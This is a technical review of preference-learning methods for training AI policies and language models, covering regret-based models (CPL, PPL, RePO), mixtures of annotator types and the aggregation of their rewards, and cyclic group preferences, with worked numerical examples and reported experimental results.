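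Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) puts this expression into the regret model. Leaving out discounting, the probability of a preference is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\sigma_1}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{\sigma_2}\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

Suppose the policy gives the two actions in one segment probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in the other 0.4 and 0.25. The products are 0.4 and 0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds of preferring the first segment are 4 to 1, so the predicted probability is 0.8. If the labeller prefers the first segment, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in the second.

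CPL only has to train one network, the policy. The policy's probabilities must sum to 1 in each state, which removes the free constant that caused problems earlier. Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited labels that follow regret, CPL recovers the policy that scores best when the bonus for variety is included. They also show that DPO is a special case of CPL in which each segment contains one action and both segments start in the same state. Developers who use DPO on chatbot replies are therefore already using a one-step version of regret-based learning.

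When labels are limited, many policies fit them equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's sum of log-probabilities by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 before subtracting it from the preferred segment's sum. If training raises both sums by 1, the difference stays the same without $\lambda$ but grows by 0.5 with $\lambda = 0.5$. This encourages the policy to stay close to the recorded behaviour.

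### Tests on simulated robots

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer and pressing a button. They recorded policies that succeeded about half the time and cut the recordings into segments of 64 steps. An expert policy that always succeeded provided the simulated regret labels. In the "dense" datasets, the labels covered every possible pair among 2,500 segments, while in the "sparse" ones, each of 20,000 segments appeared in a single comparison.

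The main competitor, P-IQL, learns a reward function and then maximises it with reinforcement learning. A simpler method first imitates all the segments and then only the preferred ones. The table shows success rates averaged over the six tasks.

| Input and labels | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact positions, dense | 51% | 56% | 67% |
| Camera images, dense | 53% | 61% | 65% |
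| Exact positions, sparse | 51% | 63% | 68% |
| Camera images, sparse | 54% | 65% | 65% |

CPL's advantage was largest when each segment appeared in many comparisons, and disappeared with images and sparse labels. With images, CPL used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for P-IQL. However, CPL needs a lot of memory for long segments, and the developer has to know how strongly labellers discount the future.

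All of these labels followed regret by construction. In a smaller test, Hejna and colleagues used 100 or 500 human labels per dataset to train simulated walking and hopping robots. They first fitted a model that predicted a person's preference between whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs for CPL. CPL scored 109 to P-IQL's 89 on one hopping dataset, but 48 to P-IQL's 72 on one walking dataset. They suggest that the labels for the walking dataset didn't follow regret, because one person had produced them using rules planned in advance. That is plausible, but if so, CPL can do much worse than the standard method when its assumption is wrong.

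### When the behaviour comes from a weaker policy

The optimal advantage judges an action as if every later decision will be optimal. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that regret should instead reflect what the policy that produced the behaviour would actually do next. If that policy is $\mu$, they define the regret of an action as

$$V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a),$$

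where $Q^{\mu}$ is the total reward to expect after taking the action and then following $\mu$.

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal, each step gives a reward of −1, and the robot takes a step in the right direction. The optimal advantage is 0. If the robot's policy usually takes another 10 steps to reach the goal, $Q^{\mu}$ is −11 and the regret is 6. Cho and colleagues worry that a learner which assumes optimal behaviour will attribute bad results to the environment when they came from a weak policy. If one policy does well from a state and another does badly, the learner may infer that the state is risky.

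Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL) requires a record of which policy $\mu$ produced each segment. The gap between $Q^*$ and $Q^{\mu}$ provably equals $\alpha$ times the total expected KL divergence of $\mu$ from the optimal policy over the states that $\mu$ goes on to visit. PPL estimates this gap from the next few steps of the recorded segment and subtracts it from CPL's score. With no steps of look-ahead, PPL reduces to CPL.

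Cho and colleagues used the same six tasks and the same kind of simulated labels. One dataset came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and the other also included policies that succeeded only 20% of the time.

| Source of segments and labels | Imitation | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar policies, dense | 58% | 63% | 51% | 68% |
| Similar policies, sparse | 55% | 69% | 51% | 72% |
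| Mixed policies, dense | 43% | 52% | 34% | 57% |
| Mixed policies, sparse | 44% | 58% | 40% | 66% |

PPL had the best average on all four datasets, but P-IQL was better at opening the door on each of them. PPL used about 6% as many parameters as P-IQL. When the policies were unknown, Cho and colleagues treated every recorded action as the only one its policy would have taken. This reduced performance slightly when the policies were similar and substantially when they were mixed.

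CPL did worse than imitation here, whereas Hejna and colleagues found the opposite. The first dataset used Hejna and colleagues' recordings, but Cho and colleagues created new labels and skipped a step that makes the simulated expert's judgements more accurate, so their labels may have been noisier. If that explains the difference, CPL is sensitive to label quality, which matters when people provide the labels.

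The experiments also can't show which definition of regret describes people's preferences, because no person provided labels. A labeller who sees a three-second clip may not know how the robot would continue. They might assume competent behaviour, as CPL does, or guess from the clumsiness they have just watched, which is closer to PPL.

### Changing the labellers instead

A developer could also keep a convenient preference model and encourage people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the van game. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret, trained people to calculate one of these quantities, or changed only the question. For partial return, they asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and for regret, "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They also trained some people on the van game and then had them label a different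 game about a spaceship.

The table shows how often each model correctly predicted people's preferences without the intervention and with it.

| Intervention | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 49% → 75% | 56% → 76% |
| Training, same game | 54% → 76% | 69% → 75% |
| Training, different game | 60% → 86% | 73% → 73% |
| Changing the question | 55% → 65% | 70% → 69% |

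Displaying the numbers had a large effect on both models, but it requires knowing the true reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. Training could work in practice, though it roughly doubled the length of a session. The trained groups also had to answer a different question, picking the path with the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score" instead of the one they preferred, so the measured effect combines the training and the new question. Each group in the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people, so one unusual labeller could noticeably change the result.

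Training people to use regret didn't carry over to the spaceship game. Participants found it harder to stay focused on regret than on partial return, rating the difficulty 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2. People also already followed regret fairly well without training, which left less room for improvement.

Getting people's labels to agree more closely with a preference model didn't always produce better policies. People trained to use partial return on the van game followed it much more closely, but the rewards learned from their labels led to relatively poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's failure to identify the right reward function. Showing people the model's quantity and changing the question they were asked generally did improve the policies. This was true even of the regret question, which had barely changed how well regret predicted people's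 labels.

The researchers wanted to change how people express their goals without changing the goals themselves. They could check this in a game whose rewards they had taught participants, but a developer usually can't. In the spaceship study, people trained on partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 6.6 for regret, so some were probably giving answers they didn't fully endorse. Their labels recorded which option had the higher score so far rather than which one they preferred.

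This isn't necessarily a problem if the algorithm interprets the answers correctly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare labels to survey responses, which always depend partly on the question. They suggest collecting both kinds of label, because one kind can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and the other can show that buying the ticket was a mistake. But in a version of the van game that involved chance, a question meant to draw attention to outcomes instead made people's answers fit the regret model significantly better. A developer who changes the question would therefore need to test how it affects people's answers.

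### Regret in language models

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies Cho and colleagues' definition to text in a method called RePO. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, and the action is the next piece. Regret is the value of continuing as well as possible from that state, minus the value of adding that piece and then letting the model that wrote the response continue.

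If $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\mu$ is the model that wrote the response, RePO estimates the negative regret of piece $t$ in a response of $T$ pieces as

$$\alpha\left[\log\frac{\pi(o_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(o_t)} + \frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\log\frac{\pi(o_{t+l})}{\mu(o_{t+l})}\right],$$

where each probability depends on the text before that piece. The first term is the one DPO uses. The second lowers the score if the policy in training would have been less likely than the original writer to continue in the same way. If it gives each later piece a probability of 0.5 and the writer gave 0.8, the second term is −0.47. A simpler version, for cases where the writer's probabilities are unknown, sets them all to 1.

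The experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The training data were about 16,000 synthetic preference pairs for general chat and about 69,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions for mathematics. One of the competing methods was KTO, which learns from responses marked as good or bad and gives losses more weight than gains. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a chat test with an AI judge, and accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH.

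| Test | Model size | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 77.3 | 79.7 | 80.5 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 87.9 | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| MATH | 1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
| MATH | 4B | 56.7 | 67.4 | 65.5 |

RePO beat DPO in every row, by between 1 and 16 points. On another chat test, AlpacaEval 2, the smaller model's win rate was 44% with RePO and 26% with DPO. Correcting for answer length reduced the lead from 18 points to 13, so some of it probably came from longer answers. KTO was about as good as RePO overall, and with the larger model it did better on all five mathematics tests in the study. Since KTO doesn't use regret, RePO's lead over DPO is weak evidence that regret caused the improvement.

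The training data provide even less evidence about how people judge text. The mathematics labels depended only on whether the final answer was correct, and the chat preferences were synthetic. The experiments also didn't include human comparisons of unfinished reasoning, which much of the paper's argument for regret relies on.

One follow-up did use unfinished solutions. The researchers removed the last 16 to 80 tokens, including the answer, from correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised DPO's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.6% to 77.7% with the smaller model, while RePO stayed at about 80%. The paper concludes that RePO has a built-in preference for finished solutions, which DPO has to learn from examples. However, DPO scored 77.3% on the same test in the main comparison without the extra pairs, so the gain may partly reflect differences between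 training runs.

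## What if the labels come from several kinds of people?

The regret model changes what a labeller compares, but it still assumes that one reward function describes everybody. A mixture model drops that assumption. It divides labellers into annotator types, gives each type its own reward function and keeps the Boltzmann formula within each type. If type $k$ makes up a share $\eta_k$ of the labellers and gives option A a reward of $r_A^k$, a randomly chosen labeller prefers A to B with probability

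$$P(A \succ B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\,\sigma(r_A^k - r_B^k).$$

Suppose half the labellers prefer A by a reward gap of 4 and the other half are indifferent. The first half choose A 98% of the time and the rest 50%, so the pooled figure is 74%. Fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to that figure gives a gap of 1.05, although the average gap across the two groups is 2. The logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps, so a strong preference adds little to the pooled percentage. *The Sign Estimator* likewise criticizes the standard fit for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

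### Different values or different levels of care

People who want the same thing can still disagree if some of them pay less attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe this with one shared reward function and a separate inverse temperature $\theta_a$ for each annotator:

$$P_a(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_a(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad 0 \le \theta_a \le 1.$$

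When A's reward is 4 higher than B's, an annotator chooses A 98% of the time if $\theta_a$ is 1, 73% if it is 0.25 and 50% if it is 0. Carelessness can lower this figure only to 50%, whereas an annotator with different values could choose B 98% of the time. In another version of the model, each annotator answers some fraction of the questions at random and the rest carefully. This amounts to Christiano and colleagues' 10% allowance for random answers, with a different rate for each person.

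A company can estimate $\theta_a$ by mixing in "golden questions" whose answers it already knows. Liu and colleagues conclude that these should have very clear answers and look like ordinary questions. In their experiments with paid online participants, golden questions revealed more about annotators' behaviour than the usual attention checks. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each annotator's reliability from the preference data while training the policy, so it requires a record of who gave each label.

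Suppose a fifth of the annotators consistently disagree with the rest about political answers. A model in which annotators differ only in reliability can fit this only by giving that fifth a low $\theta_a$, so it discounts their labels as if they were careless.

### Why separate comparisons hide the types

Two equal groups with opposite reward gaps of 4 produce the same 50–50 split as a population with no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises another possibility, that some people would have declared a tie if the form had allowed it.

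*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style. If half the population has weights $v$ and the other half has $-v$, the labels for every pair of responses split 50–50, whatever $v$ is. Even with infinitely many people, one label from each is therefore not enough to learn what either half cares about.

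A second label from the same person helps a lot in distinguishing people with strong opposing preferences from indifferent people. In the example with opposite gaps of 4, someone who judges the pair twice gives the same answer 96% of the time if their errors are independent, compared with 50% for an indifferent person. With enough varied comparisons from one person, a learner can solve for all of that person's weights. But the number needed grows with the number of features, and realistic reward models have a great many features.

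The alternative is to ask each person for their favourite of three responses. Suppose half the people give A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, while the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Comparisons between any two responses still split 50–50. But only 12% choose B as their favourite of the three, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent, because neither group gives B the highest reward.

Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 result from econometrics to show that a single choice per person can identify the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people. The conditions are:

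- Each person chooses from at least three options.
- Very large weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.
- The features of every option vary freely over a range that includes zero.
- The prompts and responses a person sees don't depend on that person's preferences.

The last condition would fail if, say, a company sent its medical questions only to doctors. The proof also assumes logistic noise and rewards that are linear in the features. Whether it extends to other reward models is an open question.

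Anonymous pairs can sometimes reveal types too. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) notes that earlier work identified mixtures of Bradley-Terry models when there were enough options. This is probably because fifty options form 1,225 pairs, each with its own preference probability, while two types have only 99 free parameters. Exactly opposite types still can't be identified, since all 1,225 probabilities are then 50%. The approach also needs many labels on the same pairs, which RLHF datasets rarely have.

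### What one reward model learns from mixed labels

A developer might ignore the types of people and fit a single Bradley-Terry model. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that, if the data cover all pairs equally, the fitted rewards rank the options by their Borda count, a score from voting theory equal to each option's average probability of beating the others.

The proof uses the slope of the loss, which for each comparison is the difference between the observed and predicted probabilities. At the best fit, these differences sum to zero for each option, so its predicted average win rate equals its observed one. An option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking the options by reward gives the same order as ranking them by observed average win rate.

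The Borda order can differ from the order of average rewards. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and prefer answers without this information by a reward gap of 1, while the other 20% prefer answers with it by a gap of 6. Answers with the information then have an average reward 0.4 higher than answers without it. But 59% of the labels favour answers without it, so the fitted reward ranks those answers higher.

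No algorithm can always recover the average preference from anonymous pairs. If 60% of labels favour A, everyone might prefer A by 0.41, or half might prefer A by 10 and half prefer B by 1.39, for an average of 4.3 in favour of A. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated average can be arbitrarily large, even with two people and two options. *Distributional Preference Learning* adds that underweighting extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, since a small group with extreme views could otherwise dominate. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie, because marking down a strong rival helps their favourite.

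Compromises can win as well. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types who judge summaries:

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but is preferred to each of the others 50.3% of the time, so a single reward model fitted to all the labels ranks it first. Its fitted reward is only about 0.01 higher than the others', which would barely affect a policy unless the KL penalty were very weak.

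### When near-copies change the ranking

An option's Borda count depends on its opponents, so the ranking can change when the dataset contains a different mix of responses. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of people. One type gives A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives them 3, 9 and 4. B has the highest average reward and narrowly beats A in direct comparisons, but A does better than B against C. Raising C's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% moves A above B. This reversal happens even with unlimited data, and near-copies of C in the dataset could cause it by accident.

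To see how often this might matter, they estimated the rewards of different groups of respondents from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 20% of the questions, some change in how often each answer appeared would alter the Borda ranking. The top answer changed for 136 questions.

Procaccia and colleagues address this by giving each response a weight, which is lower if the dataset contains many similar responses, so ten near-copies count roughly as one response. The weighting works on pairs because it changes how much each comparison counts in the loss, whereas Bobu and colleagues' similarity correction cancels out when there are only two options. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy can't change the learned rewards much. In a test on one prompt, with language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard rewards far more than the weighted ones. The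 developer still has to choose a measure of similarity, and although the weighting makes the rewards more stable, it doesn't recover the average across types.

*Distributional Preference Learning* offers a way to detect disagreement when nobody recorded who gave which label. Its reward model gives each response a range of possible rewards, such as a Gaussian with its own mean and width. The researchers tested it on Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in reward on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

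They also tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A version of the new model that used a low estimate of each reward did so on 13%, and its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method can flag a disputed response, but it can't sort people into types because it doesn't connect one person's judgements across responses.

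### Sorting labellers into types

If the developer knows who gave each label, expectation-maximisation (EM) can find the types. It alternates between estimating which type each person belongs to and refitting each type's rewards. For annotator $i$, the probability of belonging to type $k$ is

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{label}_{ij})}{\sum_l \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{label}_{ij})},$$

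where $P_k(\text{label}_{ij})$ is the probability that type $k$ would give the person's $j$-th label.

Suppose two types are equally common and someone has given three labels. The current model of type 1 gives these labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the model of type 2 gives them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the person belongs to type 1 with probability 0.85. With only the first label, that probability would be 0.73. The algorithm then retrains each type's model on everybody's labels, weighting this person's labels by 0.85 for type 1 and 0.15 for type 2. It also sets each $\eta_k$ to the average probability of type $k$ across all annotators, then repeats the process.

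*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler version that assigns each person entirely to the most likely type and trains one reward model per type. The test used 60 users simulated by GPT-4, each instructed to follow one of two sets of preferences. After four rounds, the algorithm had sorted every user correctly, but real people are unlikely to fall into such distinct groups.

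Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, combines EM with DPO. It trains one policy per type and calculates $P_k$ from the rewards implied by that policy, so it needs no reward models. It also accepts choices among three or more responses. If the policies started out identical, they would explain every label equally well and never separate, so the researchers begin with a rough clustering of the annotators. EM can still settle on a poor solution.

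The test of EM-DPO used three artificial personalities that chose between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Types 1 and 2 had exactly opposite preferences, and each simulated person gave only one answer. The table shows how accurately the best-matching policy predicted each type's preferences.

| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with the true types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |
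| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| One DPO policy for everyone | 53% | 51% | 67% |

Choices among three options helped with the opposite types, as the theory predicts, though each such choice also carries more information than a choice between two. The results were still far worse than with known types, so the types were hard to find even though they are identifiable in principle.

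Another test simulated 1,500 people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, using national survey data and 32 answers per person. Average accuracy across the countries was 73.0% for one ordinary DPO policy, 73.5% for EM-DPO, and 74.0% for policies trained with the countries known. Even knowing the countries therefore improved accuracy by only one percentage point over ordinary DPO.

### Whose reward should the policy maximise?

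After finding the types, a developer still has to decide what to train. They could maximise the average reward, protect the worst-off type or give each type its own policy.

Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging the types' rewards because comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of anyone's rewards. Suppose type 1 gives responses A and B rewards of 3 and 1, and type 2 gives them 0 and 1. If each response is scored by the lower of its two rewards, A scores 0 and B scores 1, so B wins. Adding 5 to both of type 2's rewards doesn't change the predicted labels, but A now scores 3 and B still scores 1, so A wins. The average favours A both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted averages are the only rules that avoid this problem among those that combine the types' rewards for each response separately.

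Averaging the fitted rewards gives consistent labellers more influence, because a type that answers carelessly looks the same as a type with weak preferences. A lower $\beta$ and smaller rewards have the same effect on the labels.

MaxMin-RLHF instead maximises the expected reward of the worst-off type. At each step, it finds the type with the lowest expected reward under the current policy and trains the policy on that type's reward model. *MPO* (2025) shows that maximising the worst-off type's expected reward is the same as maximising a weighted average across types, where the weights are always the ones that make the average lowest.

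Chakraborty and colleagues compared this with a single reward model on simulated users from two groups, A and B, and varied how many came from each. The table shows how often the single reward model predicted each group's preferences. It also shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, chose the trained policy's answers over those of the original Tulu2-7B model.

| Training | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Win rate, A | Win rate, B |
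|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 56% | 52% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 58% | 44% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55% | 48% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55% | 45% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 58% | 60% |

As group B shrank, the single reward model's accuracy on group B's preferences fell below chance. The 1:1 row is the fairest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF, because the researchers also learned the types from evenly divided users. Across this and two other pairs of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won about 57% of the time for both sides, while the single reward model won 55% and 53% on balanced data. The test used only 50 prompts, so a 4-point difference is about two answers.

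To protect groups, Chidambaram and colleagues measure how much expected reward each type loses compared with its own best policy, and minimise the largest loss. This avoids the problem with reward levels, because adding a constant to a type's rewards raises the expected reward of both policies equally and leaves the loss unchanged. In the survey test, the largest loss fell from 3.18 with a single DPO policy to 1.73. With the artificial personalities, it fell only from 4.14 to 3.44.

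Maximising the average requires less information about annotators than either of these methods. Shirali and colleagues show that two labels from each person are enough for an approximate correction to DPO. The correction uses these labels to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, then adjusts the predicted probabilities to match. In a small simulation, it moved the policy closer to the one that maximised average reward.

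An exact correction is more expensive because it requires a label from every type of person on every pair, and it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. The researchers prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must discard all disagreements. In a test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types who liked long, short or medium-length text, the correction raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. But the researchers kept sampling labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which could be very costly with real people. They suggest it is more practical to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, relabel the data and run ordinary DPO.

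Separate policies avoid the compromise but require identifying each user's type. Shirali and colleagues also note that some matters, such as truth and safety, may call for one policy for everyone.

### Learning a new person's preferences from examples

A fixed set of types can't represent someone whose preferences match none of them. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trains a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict a person's next choice from a few comparisons they have already labelled. The model adapts to each person without retraining.

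They prove that binary labels alone can leave an error even with unlimited examples. Their simplified transformer averages the feature differences in a person's comparisons, each with a plus or minus sign set by the person's choice, and converts the average into reward weights with a fixed linear formula. With a single feature that differs by 1 in every comparison, weights of 1, 2 and 4 give averages of 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. Because the average grows more slowly than the weight, a linear formula that is right for weak preferences will underestimate strong ones.

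Sun, Xu and Wei prove that a single-layer network of this kind cannot adapt from binary labels, but they conclude more broadly that such adaptation is fundamentally impossible. Chidambaram and colleagues' result implies that enough varied binary labels determine one person's weights, so the limitation comes from the network rather than the labels.

Their remedy is to add response times, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is strong. This removed the error in theory and improved predictions on synthetic and real decision data. It may be harder with chatbot answers, since response times didn't help in Kaufmann and colleagues' test on MultiPref.

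### How many types are there?

The developer usually has to choose the number of types. Having too few groups together people who disagree, while each extra type leaves less data per type and requires another reward model or policy. Preferences may also vary continuously, in which case no number is exactly right.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models in which each ranking had its own rate of random answers. They let the data determine the number of rankings, up to five. They studied choices by seven language models as well as people, since repeated answers from one language model can also mix several rankings and so produce cycles. Each task had 50 items, and the language models compared every pair many times.

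One task used dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Human answers split into three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored doctors and executives, and a third had the remaining 15%. Answers from Google's Gemma 4 31B fit a single ranking that was similar to the largest human one and unrelated to the smallest, while those from DeepSeek-R1 14B split into the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted rankings.

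The mixture usually predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, and its advantage was largest on the moral dilemmas and on comparing the half-lives of atoms. Half-life comparisons have correct answers, so several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third by population among the 50 cities in some of its rankings and forty-first in its main one.

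The exact counts are less certain. In simulations, the method recovered up to four rankings well but became less reliable with five, which is close to the number it found for DeepSeek-R1 on the moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors shared across comparisons can look like separate rankings. A developer who finds several types in a preference dataset would therefore need other evidence, such as the annotators' own explanations, before treating them as groups with different values.

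## What if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A?

A group of labellers can have cyclic preferences even if each of them ranks the options consistently. Most may prefer A to B, most B to C and most C to A, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. No reward function can represent this pattern, whatever noise curve the developer chooses. A general preference model can, because it predicts the probability for each pair without giving either option a reward. This ability is more useful the more often cycles occur, but it is harder to establish how often they occur than to show that they can.

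### Three dice that beat one another

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate a cycle with a version of a classic dice puzzle. Die A has the faces 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. Rolling A against B has nine equally likely results. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while its 9 beats all three of B's faces, so A wins five times out of nine. B also beats C five times out of nine, and C beats A equally often.

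Treat each die as one option, and suppose that people prefer whichever die rolls higher. A reward function that matched the majority would need $r_A > r_B$, $r_B > r_C$ and $r_C > r_A$, which would make $r_A$ larger than itself. The Bradley-Terry formula fails for the same reason. A win rate of 5/9 requires a reward gap of $\ln(5/4) \approx 0.22$, so the three gaps would have to add up to 0.67. But for any rewards at all,

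$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three dice the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.687 for a model that knows the true probabilities, so a developer who watched only the loss would hardly notice the cycle. The error is larger if the data leave out the comparison between A and C. The fit then places A above B and B above C, and predicts that A beats C 61% of the time, when the true figure is 44%.

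Munos and colleagues treat the same nine numbers as scores that three people give to three responses, to show how a cycle can arise even when each person's preferences are consistent.

| | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | C, A, B |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | B, C, A |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

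### Wrong probabilities and wrong directions

Rewards can fail to match the exact probabilities of people's choices even without a cycle, but they can fail to match which option the majority prefers only if there is a cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) lists three conditions from earlier work that help distinguish these failures. Suppose most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the share who prefer A to C to be at least as large as the larger of those two majorities. The moderate version requires it to be at least as large as the smaller one, and the weak version requires only that it be at least 50%.

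The table applies these conditions to a case where 60% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C.

| Share who prefer A to C | Strongest condition met | What a reward function can match |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | Strong | All three probabilities, with the logistic curve |
| 82% | Strong | All three probabilities, but only with a different curve |
| 70% | Moderate | The three majorities, but not the probabilities |
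| 55% | Weak | The three majorities, but not the probabilities |
| 45% | None | At most two of the three majorities |

A new noise curve helps only in the second row. In the third and fourth rows, no curve that depends on the reward gap can work, because the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B or the gap between B and C. The rewards can still put the options in the right order.

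*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, when no pair is tied, a reward function can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. Without a cycle, one response must beat all the others. It gets the highest reward, and the same argument then applies to the remaining responses. The paper also shows that checking for cycles of three is enough. In a longer cycle, if the third response beats the first, the first three form a cycle. If the first beats the third, dropping the second leaves a shorter cycle, and the same argument applies to it.

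Their theorem guarantees that suitable rewards exist, but standard training may not find them. Suppose A beats B 51% of the time and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. The majorities rank the options A, B, C without a cycle. But with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley-Terry fit orders the options by average win rate, which is 53% for A and 72% for B, and predicts that 64% of people prefer B to A. A developer whose reward model contradicts the majority can't conclude that the preferences are cyclic, since fitting the rewards differently might recover the majority ranking.

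### Do individual people have cyclic preferences?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, reported that people make consistent and predictable cyclic choices under certain experimental conditions. He attributed this to some people comparing gambles one attribute at a time and ignoring small differences. Suppose three lotteries offer a 30% chance of \$50, a 35% chance of \$47 and a 40% chance of \$44. Someone who ignores probability differences below 8 percentage points will prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, because the prizes are larger. The probabilities of the first and third differ by 10 points, so the same person will choose between them by probability and prefer the third.

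Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) challenged this interpretation in *Transitivity of preferences*. People's answers vary when they face the same choice repeatedly, and researchers had often treated a loop in someone's most frequent answers as evidence of a cyclic preference. But a person who switches between several consistent rankings can produce the same loop, as the three people in the table do together.

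This alternative is testable because any ranking of A, B and C agrees with either one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". If a person only switches between rankings, the three choice rates must add up to between 1 and 2. The dice give a total of 1.67 and the three people give exactly 2, so a mixture of rankings can explain both. Rates of 70% on all three would add up to 2.1, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

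Regenwetter and colleagues re-examined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with people switching between transitive rankings. This removes much of the evidence that the participants lacked such rankings, though it doesn't prove that they had them.

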